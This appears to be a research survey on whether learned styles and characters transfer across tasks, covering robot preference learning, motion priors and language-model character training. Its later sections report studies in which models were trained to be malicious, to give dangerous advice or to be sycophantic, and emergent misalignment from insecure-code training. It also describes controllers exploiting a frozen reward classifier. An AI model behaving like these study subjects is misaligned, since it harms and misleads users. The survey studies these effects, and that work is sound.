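The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for picking at random among the possible actions. Random weights on the same six features were right 82.8 percent of the time, so most of this improvement did not come from knowing the person. Using a person's own weights instead of random ones added about two thirds of a correct prediction over 17 steps. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and was larger at the start, when people had the most freedom. The transferred weights predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 people, while guessing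 would have been right a third of the time.

A comparison with the average person's weights would also have been useful. If those weights had predicted just as well, the practice assembly would have shown how people in general like to work rather than how individuals differ.

Two of the failures show why predictions from learned preferences can go wrong in a new task. One participant left physically demanding actions until the end. In the practice assembly, the last actions also happened to need more mental effort, so the fitted weights included a preference for leaving mentally demanding actions until late too. The two kinds of effort did not go together in the airplane assembly, and the predictions for this person were wrong at two steps. Another participant left the propellers until last, apparently for fear of breaking them. Nothing in the practice assembly was fragile, so that preference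 could not show up there.

Nemlekar and colleagues tested only whether they could predict people's actions. No robot used the predictions to help anyone, and both tasks were assemblies.

### Shared style controls

A person who wants a robot to keep its distance could answer a series of comparisons or move a slider. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) presents a slider that should control style in the same way in every task. One neural network reduces each demonstrated movement to a code for the task, and another reduces it to a position on the slider. A third reconstructs the movement from both. People also give the same label to extreme movements that share a style, such as staying as far from the person as possible while placing a cup or pouring coffee. Training then puts movements with the same label at the same end of the slider.

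Fourteen people used the slider to choose how far a robot arm should stay from them. They practiced on two tasks, handing over a plate and placing a cup, with a simulated preview of the movement. They then used the slider without a preview when the robot poured coffee. They needed fewer attempts than with an earlier method, whose slider could have a different effect in each task, and 11 of the 14 preferred the new method.

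Participants had not used the slider for pouring before, but the robot had already been trained on the task. Each participant had given it two demonstrations of pouring before training, one for each extreme. The experiment therefore shows that people can carry over what they have learned about a consistent control to a new task. The robot could not have handled an unseen task, because the system has one task code for each task in its training data and none for other tasks.

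A follow-up study tested this approach against pairwise comparisons for setting a simulated car's speed and following distance. After ten minutes' practice with each method, ten people needed an average of 2.1 clicks or 3.9 comparisons to reach a target style. One participant complained that the two options in a comparison often raised or lowered speed and distance together when the target required raising one and lowering the other. In an earlier group without practice, the two methods did not differ significantly.

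The control also became inconsistent when the researchers gave it three dimensions, one more than driving style had here. The network used the extra dimension to store which task the car was doing, so the same style had different positions in the two driving tasks. Tirumala and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by withholding the task's identity from a shared prior. *PECAN* warns that very different tasks may not share styles at all, and in that case suggests a separate control for each group of similar tasks.

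TacStyle, a system by Robledo and colleagues, lets people request a style in words instead of using a slider. It arranges demonstrated movements along a line so that the distance between two points is proportional to how much the movements differ. Given descriptions of the two ends, such as "gentle" and "firm", a language model chooses a point that fits a request like "a bit more firmly". The system matched the requested styles, including intermediate ones absent from the training data, about as accurately as a language-conditioned policy that had labels for every style. Another language model, rather than real users, wrote the requests.

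Robledo and colleagues trained one policy to wipe a table in simulation and another to fold a T-shirt with a real arm, but did not test either policy on the other task. A firmer style of wiping meant holding the hand lower, while a tighter style of folding meant gripping the shirt in a different place. A setting learned as hand height would therefore be useless for folding the shirt, even though people may describe both styles as "firmly".

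### Robots on a new kind of task

None of these studies took a style learned from comparisons and applied it unchanged to a new kind of task. *PrefO2O* (2026) comes close in design, transferring comparison labels from several tasks, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button, to a task without labels, such as opening a door. But these benchmark tasks specify what a robot should achieve rather than how, so success on them would not show that a style had carried over.

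The best recent tests of style use labeled demonstrations. Hong and colleagues trained a robot policy on instructions that included a style, such as gripping an object low or high. They then gave it 100 demonstrations of a new task, half showing each option, without labeling which was which. The table shows the results for two styles in simulation, where the new task combined unfamiliar objects. Each style had two options, so a robot that ignored the requested style would score 50 percent.

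| Training on the new task | Task success, placing / gripping (%) | Style followed, placing / gripping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 85 | 80 / 88 |
| Demonstrations without style labels | 69 / 95 | 52 / 50 |
| Demonstrations that the system labeled itself | 86 / 95 | 83 / 90 |
| Demonstrations with correct labels | 84 / 98 | 98 / 96 |

The style carried over quite well before any further training, but the robot often failed at the task. Ordinary training on the new task erased the style, because the new demonstrations had no labels linking the movements to the words for them. Hong and colleagues solved this by also training the system to recognize styles. They froze the recognizer after the first stage of training and used it to label the new demonstrations. Across five styles, its labels were right 96 percent of the time.

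In the tests on a real arm, the two styles for pushing a bowl were passing near an obstacle and passing far from it, and the two for billiards were direct and rebound shots. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary training. It had learned the new movements from demonstrations that already contained both styles, and reused only its ability to tell the styles apart. Hong and colleagues do not report how the robot would have done at either task without those demonstrations.

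Training from comparisons can erase earlier learning in a similar way. *FLoRA* (2025) found that adapting a robot's reward model to a new style with a small number of comparisons severely damaged the original reward. To prevent this, it keeps the original model fixed and learns a small addition to it. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead freezes the robot's policy and trains a separate network to adjust the robot's actions toward a user's preferences. Both methods aim to add a style without losing the original task, which is a different problem from carrying the style to another task. Carrying a style to new tasks has been tested more with frozen models of natural movement learned from recorded motion.

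A robot can perform worse in a new setting even when the task stays the same. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, a policy trained on demonstrations of preferences completed 85 percent of tasks in familiar layouts but only 37 percent when the objects were arranged in an unseen layout. The preference score, which counts a failed task as zero, fell from 82 to 28 percent. Dividing each score by the success rate gives the average preference score on completed tasks, which fell only from 97 to 76 percent. As in Hong and colleagues' simulations, the robot's success at the task declined more than its adherence to the learned style.

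Performance also remained poor when both the task and the layout were new, and more data helped less in that case than when only the layout was new. Even in familiar settings, the policy learned preferences better from five layouts than from two, given the same number of demonstrations. It also improved when the training included the same tasks without any preference, probably because these examples helped to separate the style from the task.

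## Why can some motion priors be reused on new tasks and others not?

Motion priors provide the most direct measurements of reuse across tasks. A motion prior is a model that scores how natural a new movement is. It learns from recordings of people moving, whereas the robot styles were learned from preference comparisons. Researchers can freeze a motion prior, give a simulated character a new task, and measure how well the character does. Some frozen priors work at least as well as a prior trained specially for the task, while others fail even when the task stays the same.

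### A classifier that judges movement

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted simulated characters to move like the people in a set of recordings while doing tasks that the recordings might not show, such as dribbling a ball. Their adversarial motion prior is a classifier, a neural network that learns to tell recorded motion from the character's own. It receives two successive moments of a movement, described by the joint angles, the speeds, and the positions of the hands and feet. It does not receive the goal of the task. Training repeats four steps:

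1. The character attempts the task with its current controller.
2. The classifier gives each moment of the attempt a score D, which should be 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion.
3. The classifier trains on a fresh mixture, half from the recordings and half from the character's recent attempts.
4. The controller trains to earn more reward.

The score becomes a style reward through the formula

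style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when the classifier scores a movement as a recording (D = 1), 0.75 when the score is ambiguous (D = 0), and 0 when it scores the movement as clearly fake (D = −1). The total reward is half the task reward plus half the style reward. As the character improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences between its movements and the recordings, and the controller then learns to remove those too.

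Peng and colleagues argued that a single prior could serve many tasks because the classifier never receives the goal. In their experiments, however, they trained a new classifier for every controller and reused only the recordings. For example, 18 seconds of someone walking like a zombie supplied the style for walking in a set direction, going to a target and dribbling. In the terms used for other kinds of style, each controller learned the style afresh, although this required no new recordings. They acknowledge that the classifier might also learn something about the task, since half of its training examples come from a character doing that task.

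Zombie characters also scored lower than characters trained on ordinary walking, jogging and running. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.50 compared with 0.63 at reaching a target, and 0.60 compared with 0.78 at dribbling, probably because zombies are slow.

### Judging movement by predicting noise

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, built a prior that can stay frozen. They call it a score-matching motion prior, and it uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. To train it, they add random noise to short recordings of movement, ten frames long, and the network learns to predict the noise. This requires no character and no task. They then freeze the network and use it to judge a character's movement in much the same way. They add noise to the movement, ask the network to predict the noise, and penalize the character for the error:

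style reward = exp(−w × squared error)

The number w sets how sharply the reward falls as the error grows.

An invented example, which leaves out the scaling that real models use, shows why the error in predicting the noise measures how unnatural a movement is. Suppose the knee rises by 40 degrees in every recorded step. A character raises its knee by 60 degrees and the noise adds 5, so the network receives 65. The network was trained only on 40-degree steps with noise added, so it predicts that the noise is 25. The error is 20 degrees, which is the difference between the character's step and the recorded ones. If the character had raised its knee by 42 degrees with the same noise, the network would have received 47 and predicted 7, and the error would have been 2 degrees.

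The network's predictions are unreliable for movements far from its training recordings unless heavy noise blurs the differences, but heavy noise also hides small faults. Earlier methods picked a noise level at random each time. Mu and colleagues instead average the error over three fixed levels, which makes the reward much steadier. When characters learned a backflip from one recording, this reduced the average position error from 0.195 to 0.069 meters. With random levels, some characters stood still or fell backward.

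The diffusion model can also generate natural starting poses for each attempt, so the recordings are no longer needed once it has been trained. But training a character with it takes longer. Teaching one to reach targets while lifting its knees high took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours using a classifier trained only on that style. The finished controllers run equally fast because neither uses its prior after training.

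### The same prior for different tasks

Mu and colleagues compared their prior with a classifier trained alongside each new controller and with a frozen classifier. They first trained the frozen classifier together with one controller, then fixed it and used it to train a new controller on the same task.

One comparison covered 12 styles, including zombie, chicken and skipping, on the task of reaching a target. The score-matching prior was a single network trained on 20 hours of walking in 100 styles, and a label specified which style to score. Each retrained classifier used only the recordings of its own style. A separate network measured how often the characters showed the intended style. This style accuracy averaged 0.962 for both the retrained classifiers and the score-matching prior, and 0.205 for the frozen classifiers.

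The characters trained with frozen classifiers still reached the target fairly well, with an average task return (the reward collected, scaled from 0 to 1) of 0.771, compared with 0.874 and 0.879 for the other two methods. With the airplane style, in which people walk with their arms spread, the frozen classifier gave a task return of 0.871 and a style accuracy of zero. For several other styles, the results varied so much between runs that the frozen classifier seems to have worked in one run and failed in the rest.

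The score-matching prior did clearly worse than the retrained classifier on only one style, skipping, with an accuracy of 0.646 against 0.985. Its results for skipping also varied a lot between runs, and Mu and colleagues don't explain why. The retrained classifier did worse on walking with the hands between the legs, where it scored 0.690 and the score-matching prior scored 0.978.

This comparison shows that one frozen prior can supply many styles for one task. Mu and colleagues tested whether one frozen prior can also serve several tasks by training it on recordings of running and using it for three. In steering, the character has to travel in one direction at a set speed while facing another. In the target task, it has to reach a point on the floor. In dodging, it has less than half a second to react to a ball flying at it at 20 to 25 meters per second. They also trained a prior on three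 short clips, one each of walking, jogging and running, for the task of matching a set speed.

| Task | No prior | Retrained classifier | Frozen classifier | Score-matching prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a target | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Matching a speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

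Dodging is a new kind of task because the character succeeds by avoiding the ball rather than by reaching a particular place. The recordings contained no dodging, but the characters trained with the score-matching prior learned to jump and duck out of the way.

A style reward can improve performance on the task itself because learning by trial and error often gets stuck well short of the best controller. A character with no prior has to learn to stay on its feet while also learning to dodge a ball. The style reward guides it toward movements that keep people upright, so it can use more of its practice to learn to dodge. If training always found the best possible controller, adding a style reward could never raise the task return, since the controller would have to give up some task performance for style.

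The table gives limited evidence about style, partly because Mu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the style reward for each task. The task and style rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.9 when characters reached for a target, 0.5 and 0.5 in steering, and 0.6 and 1.2 in dodging. The number w also changed, from 4 in the target and dodging tasks to 6 in steering. The prior therefore passed the more lenient test, which allows only its strength to be adjusted, but was not shown to work unchanged. The retrained classifier kept weights of 0.5 and 0.5 throughout, so better weights might have improved its results, especially on dodging. Even in steering, where both methods used the same weights, their style rewards may not have been equally strong, because they are on different scales.

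The table also reports only success at the task. Mu and colleagues measured style accuracy for one task, reaching a target, and judged the movements in the others by eye. They have good evidence that a frozen prior can carry general human-like movement to a new kind of task, but they did not measure whether a distinctive style such as the zombie walk would carry over too.

### Why new controllers exploit a frozen classifier

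Suppose a cashier learns to spot forged banknotes by studying real notes and one forger's fakes. If that forger always gets the blue ink wrong, checking the ink is enough. A second forger who gets the ink right but uses ordinary paper could then pass notes that any customer would reject. The cashier would soon learn to check the paper if they kept seeing the second forger's notes marked as fakes.

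A frozen classifier has the same weakness. It learned to separate recorded motion from one controller's motion, but its training did not determine how it should score movements found in neither, so it gives some of them high scores by mistake. A new controller tries many movements as it learns, and when one of them earns an undeserved reward, training makes that movement more common. A classifier that is still learning would soon be trained on that movement as an example of the character's own motion and would lower its score, but a frozen one keeps rewarding it.

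Mu and colleagues found that as a new controller trained, the frozen classifier became worse at telling the controller's movements from the recordings, even though the movements often looked unnatural. A change of task can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier had been trained on the same task. Frozen classifiers also did worse than retrained ones when there was no task reward and characters only had to imitate a single recording. The average position error was 0.246 meters with a frozen classifier, compared with 0.046 with either a retrained classifier or the score-matching prior.

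Late in its training, the classifier is probably trained mostly on subtle faults, because the first controller has by then learned to move almost like the recordings. A new controller starts out moving very badly, so its movements are far from the classifier's recent training examples. The diffusion model isn't trained against a particular controller, and the heavily noised recordings in its training cover a much wider range of inputs. It can therefore still guide a clumsy character back toward natural movement.

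The frozen classifier's failures also look different from task to task. In the 12-style comparison, most characters reached the target without showing the style, so they had found a way to earn style reward without interfering with the task. With the running recordings, characters did much worse at steering and reaching a target than characters with no prior, seemingly because the movements that earned undeserved style reward conflicted with the task.

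A similar problem could affect a style cost learned from people's comparisons. A planner that minimizes this cost may find a movement unlike any that people judged, for which the cost is wrong. Zhou and Dragan reduced this risk by repeatedly asking people about variants of the planner's current best movement. This resembles retraining the classifier as the character improves.

### How a fixed classifier can still be useful

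Another way to prevent exploitation is to restrict what the character can do. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained two controllers for a character with a sword and shield. The low-level controller, which moves the joints, learned from 187 recordings, about 30 minutes in total, over roughly ten years of simulated practice. A classifier rewarded it for moving like the recordings, and a second reward encouraged it to learn many different skills, each with its own numerical code. Peng and colleagues then kept the low-level controller unchanged and, for each new task, trained only a high-level controller, which chooses a code six times a second.

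Peng and colleagues also kept the classifier fixed and used it as a style reward for the high-level controller. This controller could not exploit the classifier with arbitrary joint movements, because every movement had to pass through a low-level controller that had learned to move naturally. They report that this largely eliminated such exploitation. The style reward was still needed to prevent jitter, which occurred when the high-level controller switched codes too abruptly. Its weight was only 0.1, against 0.9 for the task reward. They showed its effect in a video but didn't measure it, so the natural movement on new tasks was probably due mostly to the low-level controller.

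The same restriction can make a task harder or easier. The table compares this system with controllers trained from scratch on each task, without recordings.

| Task | From scratch | With the fixed low-level controller |
|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Move in one direction while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 |
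| Knock over an object with the sword | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Reusing the low-level controller reduced performance most on the task of going to a location. Characters trained from scratch could throw themselves toward the target with wild, energetic movements that the low-level controller had not learned. Reuse made touching a point with the sword easier, apparently because the character could choose among well-coordinated postures instead of having to discover them.

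### A prior knows only what people recorded

A prior that has been frozen successfully can still be unsuitable for some tasks. In *AMP*, characters had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, the task return was 0.90. With walking alone it fell to 0.46, because the characters never broke into a run, and with running alone it was 0.63, because they could not move slowly enough. These classifiers were not frozen, so exploitation did not cause the lower returns. The style reward worked as intended, but the recordings lacked movements that the task required.

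The variety of examples seems to matter more than their total length. The walking recordings lasted almost four minutes. Mu and colleagues' three clips totaled only three seconds, but they included all three gaits. Characters trained with them followed speeds from 1.2 to 6.8 meters per second and learned transitions that no clip showed, such as slowing from a run to a walk. The two tasks differed slightly, but the contrast is large, and retrained classifiers did almost as well as score matching with the same three clips.

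Some tasks involve things that a prior has no way to represent. A prior trained on people running has no input for a box, so it can't score how naturally someone lifts one. For carrying a box and for climbing stairs, Mu and colleagues trained new priors on recordings that included the position of the box or the staircase. With the box prior, characters picked up and delivered the box in 99.7 percent of attempts. The recordings were not accurate enough to show exactly how hands touch a box, so copying them too strictly could make the character drop it. Mu and colleagues therefore capped the style reward while the character did badly at the task, and raised the cap as it improved.

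However, an existing prior can supply combinations of styles that nobody recorded. Mu and colleagues scored a character's upper body with the airplane style and its lower body with the high-knees style, and the character reached targets with its arms spread and its knees high. Very different styles were harder to combine because the legs and arms have to work together, and simply mixing them could weaken both styles. Predicting the noise over several steps instead of one gave better results but took more computation.

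### Humanoid robots that have to leave the recording

When someone pushes a robot, it may need to move in a way that no recording shows. Several projects from 2026 try to keep the robot's movement human-like without making it follow a recording at such moments. They differ in how much of the prior they freeze.

*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses two classifiers, one for getting up after a fall and one for walking and running. During training, a simple rule selects the classifier based on the robot's state. The locomotion classifier also receives the commanded speed, so it can apply a walking standard at low speeds and a running standard at high ones. The method therefore doesn't use a single score for all movement. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds an adapter to an adversarial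 prior to account for context, but still trains the underlying classifier along with the controller.

*PFM-HR* (2026) freezes its prior, as Mu and colleagues do, but trains it on single poses in no particular order. This avoids the need for ordered clips and for running the diffusion model repeatedly during training, both of which score matching requires. The robot still learns by following recordings, but the prior reduces the reward for following them where the changes of pose have little support in the prior's training data. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes using the score-matching reward for short sequences of robot commands, so score matching isn't limited to models of the human body.

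*Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) froze a predictor instead of a score. Trained on recordings of people walking, it predicts upper-body posture and gait features, such as step length, from the legs' recent motion and the commanded speed. The robot earned a reward during training for matching these predictions. If a push makes the robot stumble, the predicted arm positions change with the motion of its legs, whereas a recording would continue unchanged. The style reward started only after the robot had learned to balance.

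In simulation, the upper body's style error was 0.31 with this method and 2.41 for a robot trained only on the task. When pushed, the two robots fell about equally often, in 4.4 and 4.1 percent of trials. A robot trained to follow recordings had the lowest style error but fell in 21.5 percent of trials. Nedelchev and colleagues tested their method only on flat-ground walking and have not yet compared it with adversarial priors. They acknowledge that the robot's leg motion can differ from the human recordings, which could make the predictions less reliable, and that their method does not correct for this.

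In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues trained a humanoid to jump onto a box, climb onto one and climb down, without using a frozen prior. They used a single video of a person for each skill. In part of its training, the robot earned a reward for matching the video. In the rest, it started from random places and earned a reward only for reaching the goal. The same controller was trained on both tasks and never received the video as an input. The table shows how often robots succeeded from starting positions well outside the recorded example.

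| Skill | Following the recording | Task reward only | Both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and jump onto a box | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Walk and climb onto a box | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Climb down | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

When the robot that followed the recording started too close to the box, it sometimes jumped backward to reach the recorded position. The robot trained only on the task leapt off the box instead of climbing down. With both kinds of training, the robot skipped the walk when it was already close enough to jump.

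Its joint angles were 54 to 90 percent further from the recording than those of the robot that followed the recording. Some of this difference is desirable, since a robot that starts next to the box shouldn't reproduce the walk. But distance from the recording can't distinguish a sensible change of plan from a loss of style. Without the practice from random starts, success at jumping onto the box fell from 0.62 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues trained a separate controller for each skill in these tests, so although the robot learned to handle new starting positions, a new skill still required a new video and more training.

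## How far does a character trained into a language model reach?

A motion prior affects a new task only if an engineer uses it to train a new controller. A character trained into a language model can affect new tasks without further training, because the same network answers every question. If a developer trains a model to be gentle with patients, some of that gentleness may also appear when the model fixes a spreadsheet. Every new subject therefore tests whether the character carries over without further training, whether or not anyone intended it to.

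### How to train a character

AI companies train characters into their assistants but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open method. They tried it with 11 characters on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters included a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, and a malicious one that hides harm in seemingly helpful advice. Training has four steps:

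1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease people gently.
2. A larger model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers a set of questions in character. The student, which is the model in training, answers the same questions without the constitution.
3. The student trains on these pairs of answers, with the teacher's answer always marked as the better one.
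4. The student then writes about itself and trains on the results. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of answers. This method needs no separate style score, because it calculates one from the model's own probabilities. An answer has a high score if training has made it more probable than it was originally. Written traits, rather than human judgments, determine which answer is preferred.

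The characters mostly change the style of a model's answers rather than their content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and protective versions of Llama all declined to help, but one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another recommended a doctor. The malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice, is an exception. It reduced Llama's score on a science test from 59 to 42 percent. Maiya and colleagues report that the other two characters they tested had little or no effect on ability, though Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell by about 7 points with each.

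Maiya and colleagues measured a model's character by its revealed preferences, without asking the model to describe itself. In each trial, they named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to choose one to adopt without saying which. The model then answered a question from a real user, and another model judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 choices, they gave each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players.

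Training raised the scores of the desired traits and lowered those of opposite traits, even though the constitutions described only what was desired. It also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

### Staying in character under pressure

Two methods of giving a model a character are easier than training. A developer can describe the character in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, or use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it writes. To compare both methods with training, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used eight versions of this instruction with 500 questions that were not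 used in training, and trained a classifier to recognize which of the 11 characters an answer came from.

Characters that existed only in the system prompt often disappeared, and the model went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Training did best on average, and adding the model's writing about itself to preference training made the character more robust.

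A second test started each conversation with an answer from the original model, before any character training. The user then asked to hear more, and the trained model replied. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the intended character in this reply (1 is perfect). It also shows how often another model judged the trained character's answers more coherent than those from prompting or steering.

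| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized after preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Recognized after both kinds of training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Steering sometimes produced a caricature. When asked about vaccines, the Llama model steered toward sarcasm wrote a long string of hyphenated insults in capital letters, while the one trained to be sarcastic made recognizable jokes. Gemma was already fairly good at following a character described in its prompt, so training improved its coherence little, if at all.

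These results are good evidence that training makes a character harder to dislodge, but weaker evidence that the character carries over to new subjects, because the training questions already covered a broad mix of topics. Language models also did most of the judging, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias.

### A familiar trait in an unfamiliar decision

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained character would carry over to a new form of decision. They wanted models to be cautious with money and other resources, but only as cautious as an agent that values x dollars at −exp(−0.01x). For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average of exp(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The sure amount with the same value is −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38, so the agent should accept a guaranteed $39 instead of the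 coin flip but turn down $37.

The constitution described this attitude, and Dhoot and colleagues trained the models on 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a research budget. They left out choices between two options with stated probabilities to save that format for testing. For comparison, they trained other models directly on that format.

Two Gemma models learned the character almost as well as if they had the constitution in their prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less on average. Further tests changed the format again, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely" or asking the model to divide a budget. In these tests, the best Qwen versions made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the models trained on the original format. But with Gemma, the models trained on the original format did as well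 or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so a developer with only one should expect lower scores.

Some of the directly trained models had clearly learned a surface habit. When they had to divide a budget, they often answered in the template from their training and put everything on the gamble. The larger Gemma model with the trained character had carried over the trait, but not at the right strength. It was too cautious in every test close to the point where the two options should be equally attractive.

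The wording of the constitution mattered too. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures to follow whenever a decision involves resources. This fits the idea that an objective carries over better than a habit, though the models may simply learn more easily from one kind of sentence. Training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

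### From one subject to another

An alarming side effect prompted the recent research on how traits spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

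Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether it is possible to predict how far such behavior would spread. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two traits. The unsafe trait meant giving dangerous advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The sycophantic trait meant agreeing with whatever the user believed.

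The researchers trained each model on a single subject. To teach the unsafe trait, they used either medicine or extreme sports, then tested the model on that subject and five others, including cooking and home repairs. To teach sycophancy, they used law or medicine, with four other subjects for testing. They used another language model to measure what fraction of the answers showed the trait. They also varied the learning rate and other settings to produce many versions of each model, from ones that had barely learned the trait to ones that showed it almost every time.

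The rates in the trained and untrained subjects were closely related:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the trait's rate in the trained subject and p_out is its rate in the untrained one. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a rate can't fall or rise much further. The intercept α sets p_out when p_in is 50 percent, and the slope β sets how quickly p_out rises with p_in.

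For models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers judged the answers. Suppose β = 0.6 and α = −0.3 (an invented value). If a model gives unsafe medical advice 80 percent of the time, then Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.84, and the formula gives −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 0.20. Since Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58, the model should give unsafe advice about home repairs 58 percent of the time. If milder training reduced the medical rate to 50 percent, the home repair rate would fall to 38 percent.

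For each of 14 pairs of subjects, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a single line to all five models. R² (the share of the variation the line accounts for) was at least 0.9 for every pair. The close fit is surprising because the models came from different developers, and one model, Falcon Mamba, has a fundamentally different architecture.

Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line is harder. The researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe behavior, and in 7 of the 50 unsafe tests the prediction was worse than guessing the left-out model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. OLMo-3 was an outlier. When it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

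The measured level of unsafe behavior also depends heavily on the criteria used to judge it. Of the same answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4 percent were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria, while 4.3 percent were misaligned by the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The slopes were similar under both sets of criteria, so the line is better for comparing how traits spread than for estimating how dangerous a model is.

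Each pair of subjects also needs its own line. To predict how far unsafe medical advice will spread to tax advice, researchers must first measure that spread in other models. With the formula, they don't have to test every new model on both subjects, but they can't use it to predict what will happen in a subject nobody has tested.

### Changing how far a trait spreads

A developer may want a model to show a trait in one subject and not in others. The usual ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large changes to the network, did not help much to limit the trait to one subject. They made the trait less common in the untrained subject mainly by making the model learn it less well in the trained one.

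Changing which part of the network was trained did alter the line. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 28 to 64 in these models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. Unsafe behavior generally spread less when these layers were later in the series. With medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

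The table shows what the lower slope would do, using the same invented intercept in both columns.

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe home-repair advice, all layers trained (β = 0.6) | Unsafe home-repair advice, last three layers trained (β = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 58% | 50% |
| 95% | 75% | 62% |

A lower slope helps only once the model has learned the trait well. Mukherjee and colleagues compared model versions trained in their early layers with versions trained in their late layers, pairing those with almost the same rate of unsafe behavior in the trained subject. Training late layers instead of early ones reduced unsafe behavior in the untrained subject by a median of only 2 percentage points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points in the 376 where both versions were unsafe at least half the time in the trained subject.

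The rate of sycophancy was about the same in the untrained subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers learned it, so α was close to 0 and β close to 1. The models seem to have learned agreeing with the user as one habit for all subjects, while unsafe advice was more like the partial sharing that people show when they learn two sets of durations.

The reason training late layers limits the spread of unsafe behavior is unknown. Steering produced the most unsafe behavior when the researchers applied it to middle layers, and its slope showed no clear trend with depth. When one of the models learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training late layers also made its improvement carry over less to other kinds of text and other languages. A developer who uses this method to contain an unwanted trait might therefore also limit the spread of useful skills.

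### Personas described in a prompt

Researchers also give models temporary personas by describing them in the prompt, for instance to simulate how a retiree in India might answer a survey. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the effects of such descriptions follow the same pattern across models.

One study changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two answers. It tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it with further training. The gain is the multiplier by which training changed each attribute's effect. If changing risk tolerance shifted the preference by 1 unit before training and 2 units after, its gain is 2.

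Training did not strengthen all the effects equally. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank for all three types. Using a separate multiplier for each combination predicted answers to new questions better than using one shared multiplier in six of the seven pairs, though the improvement was significant in only two. The improvement was largest in OLMo-3, but even there the reduction in squared error was only about 3 percent of the total squared effect.

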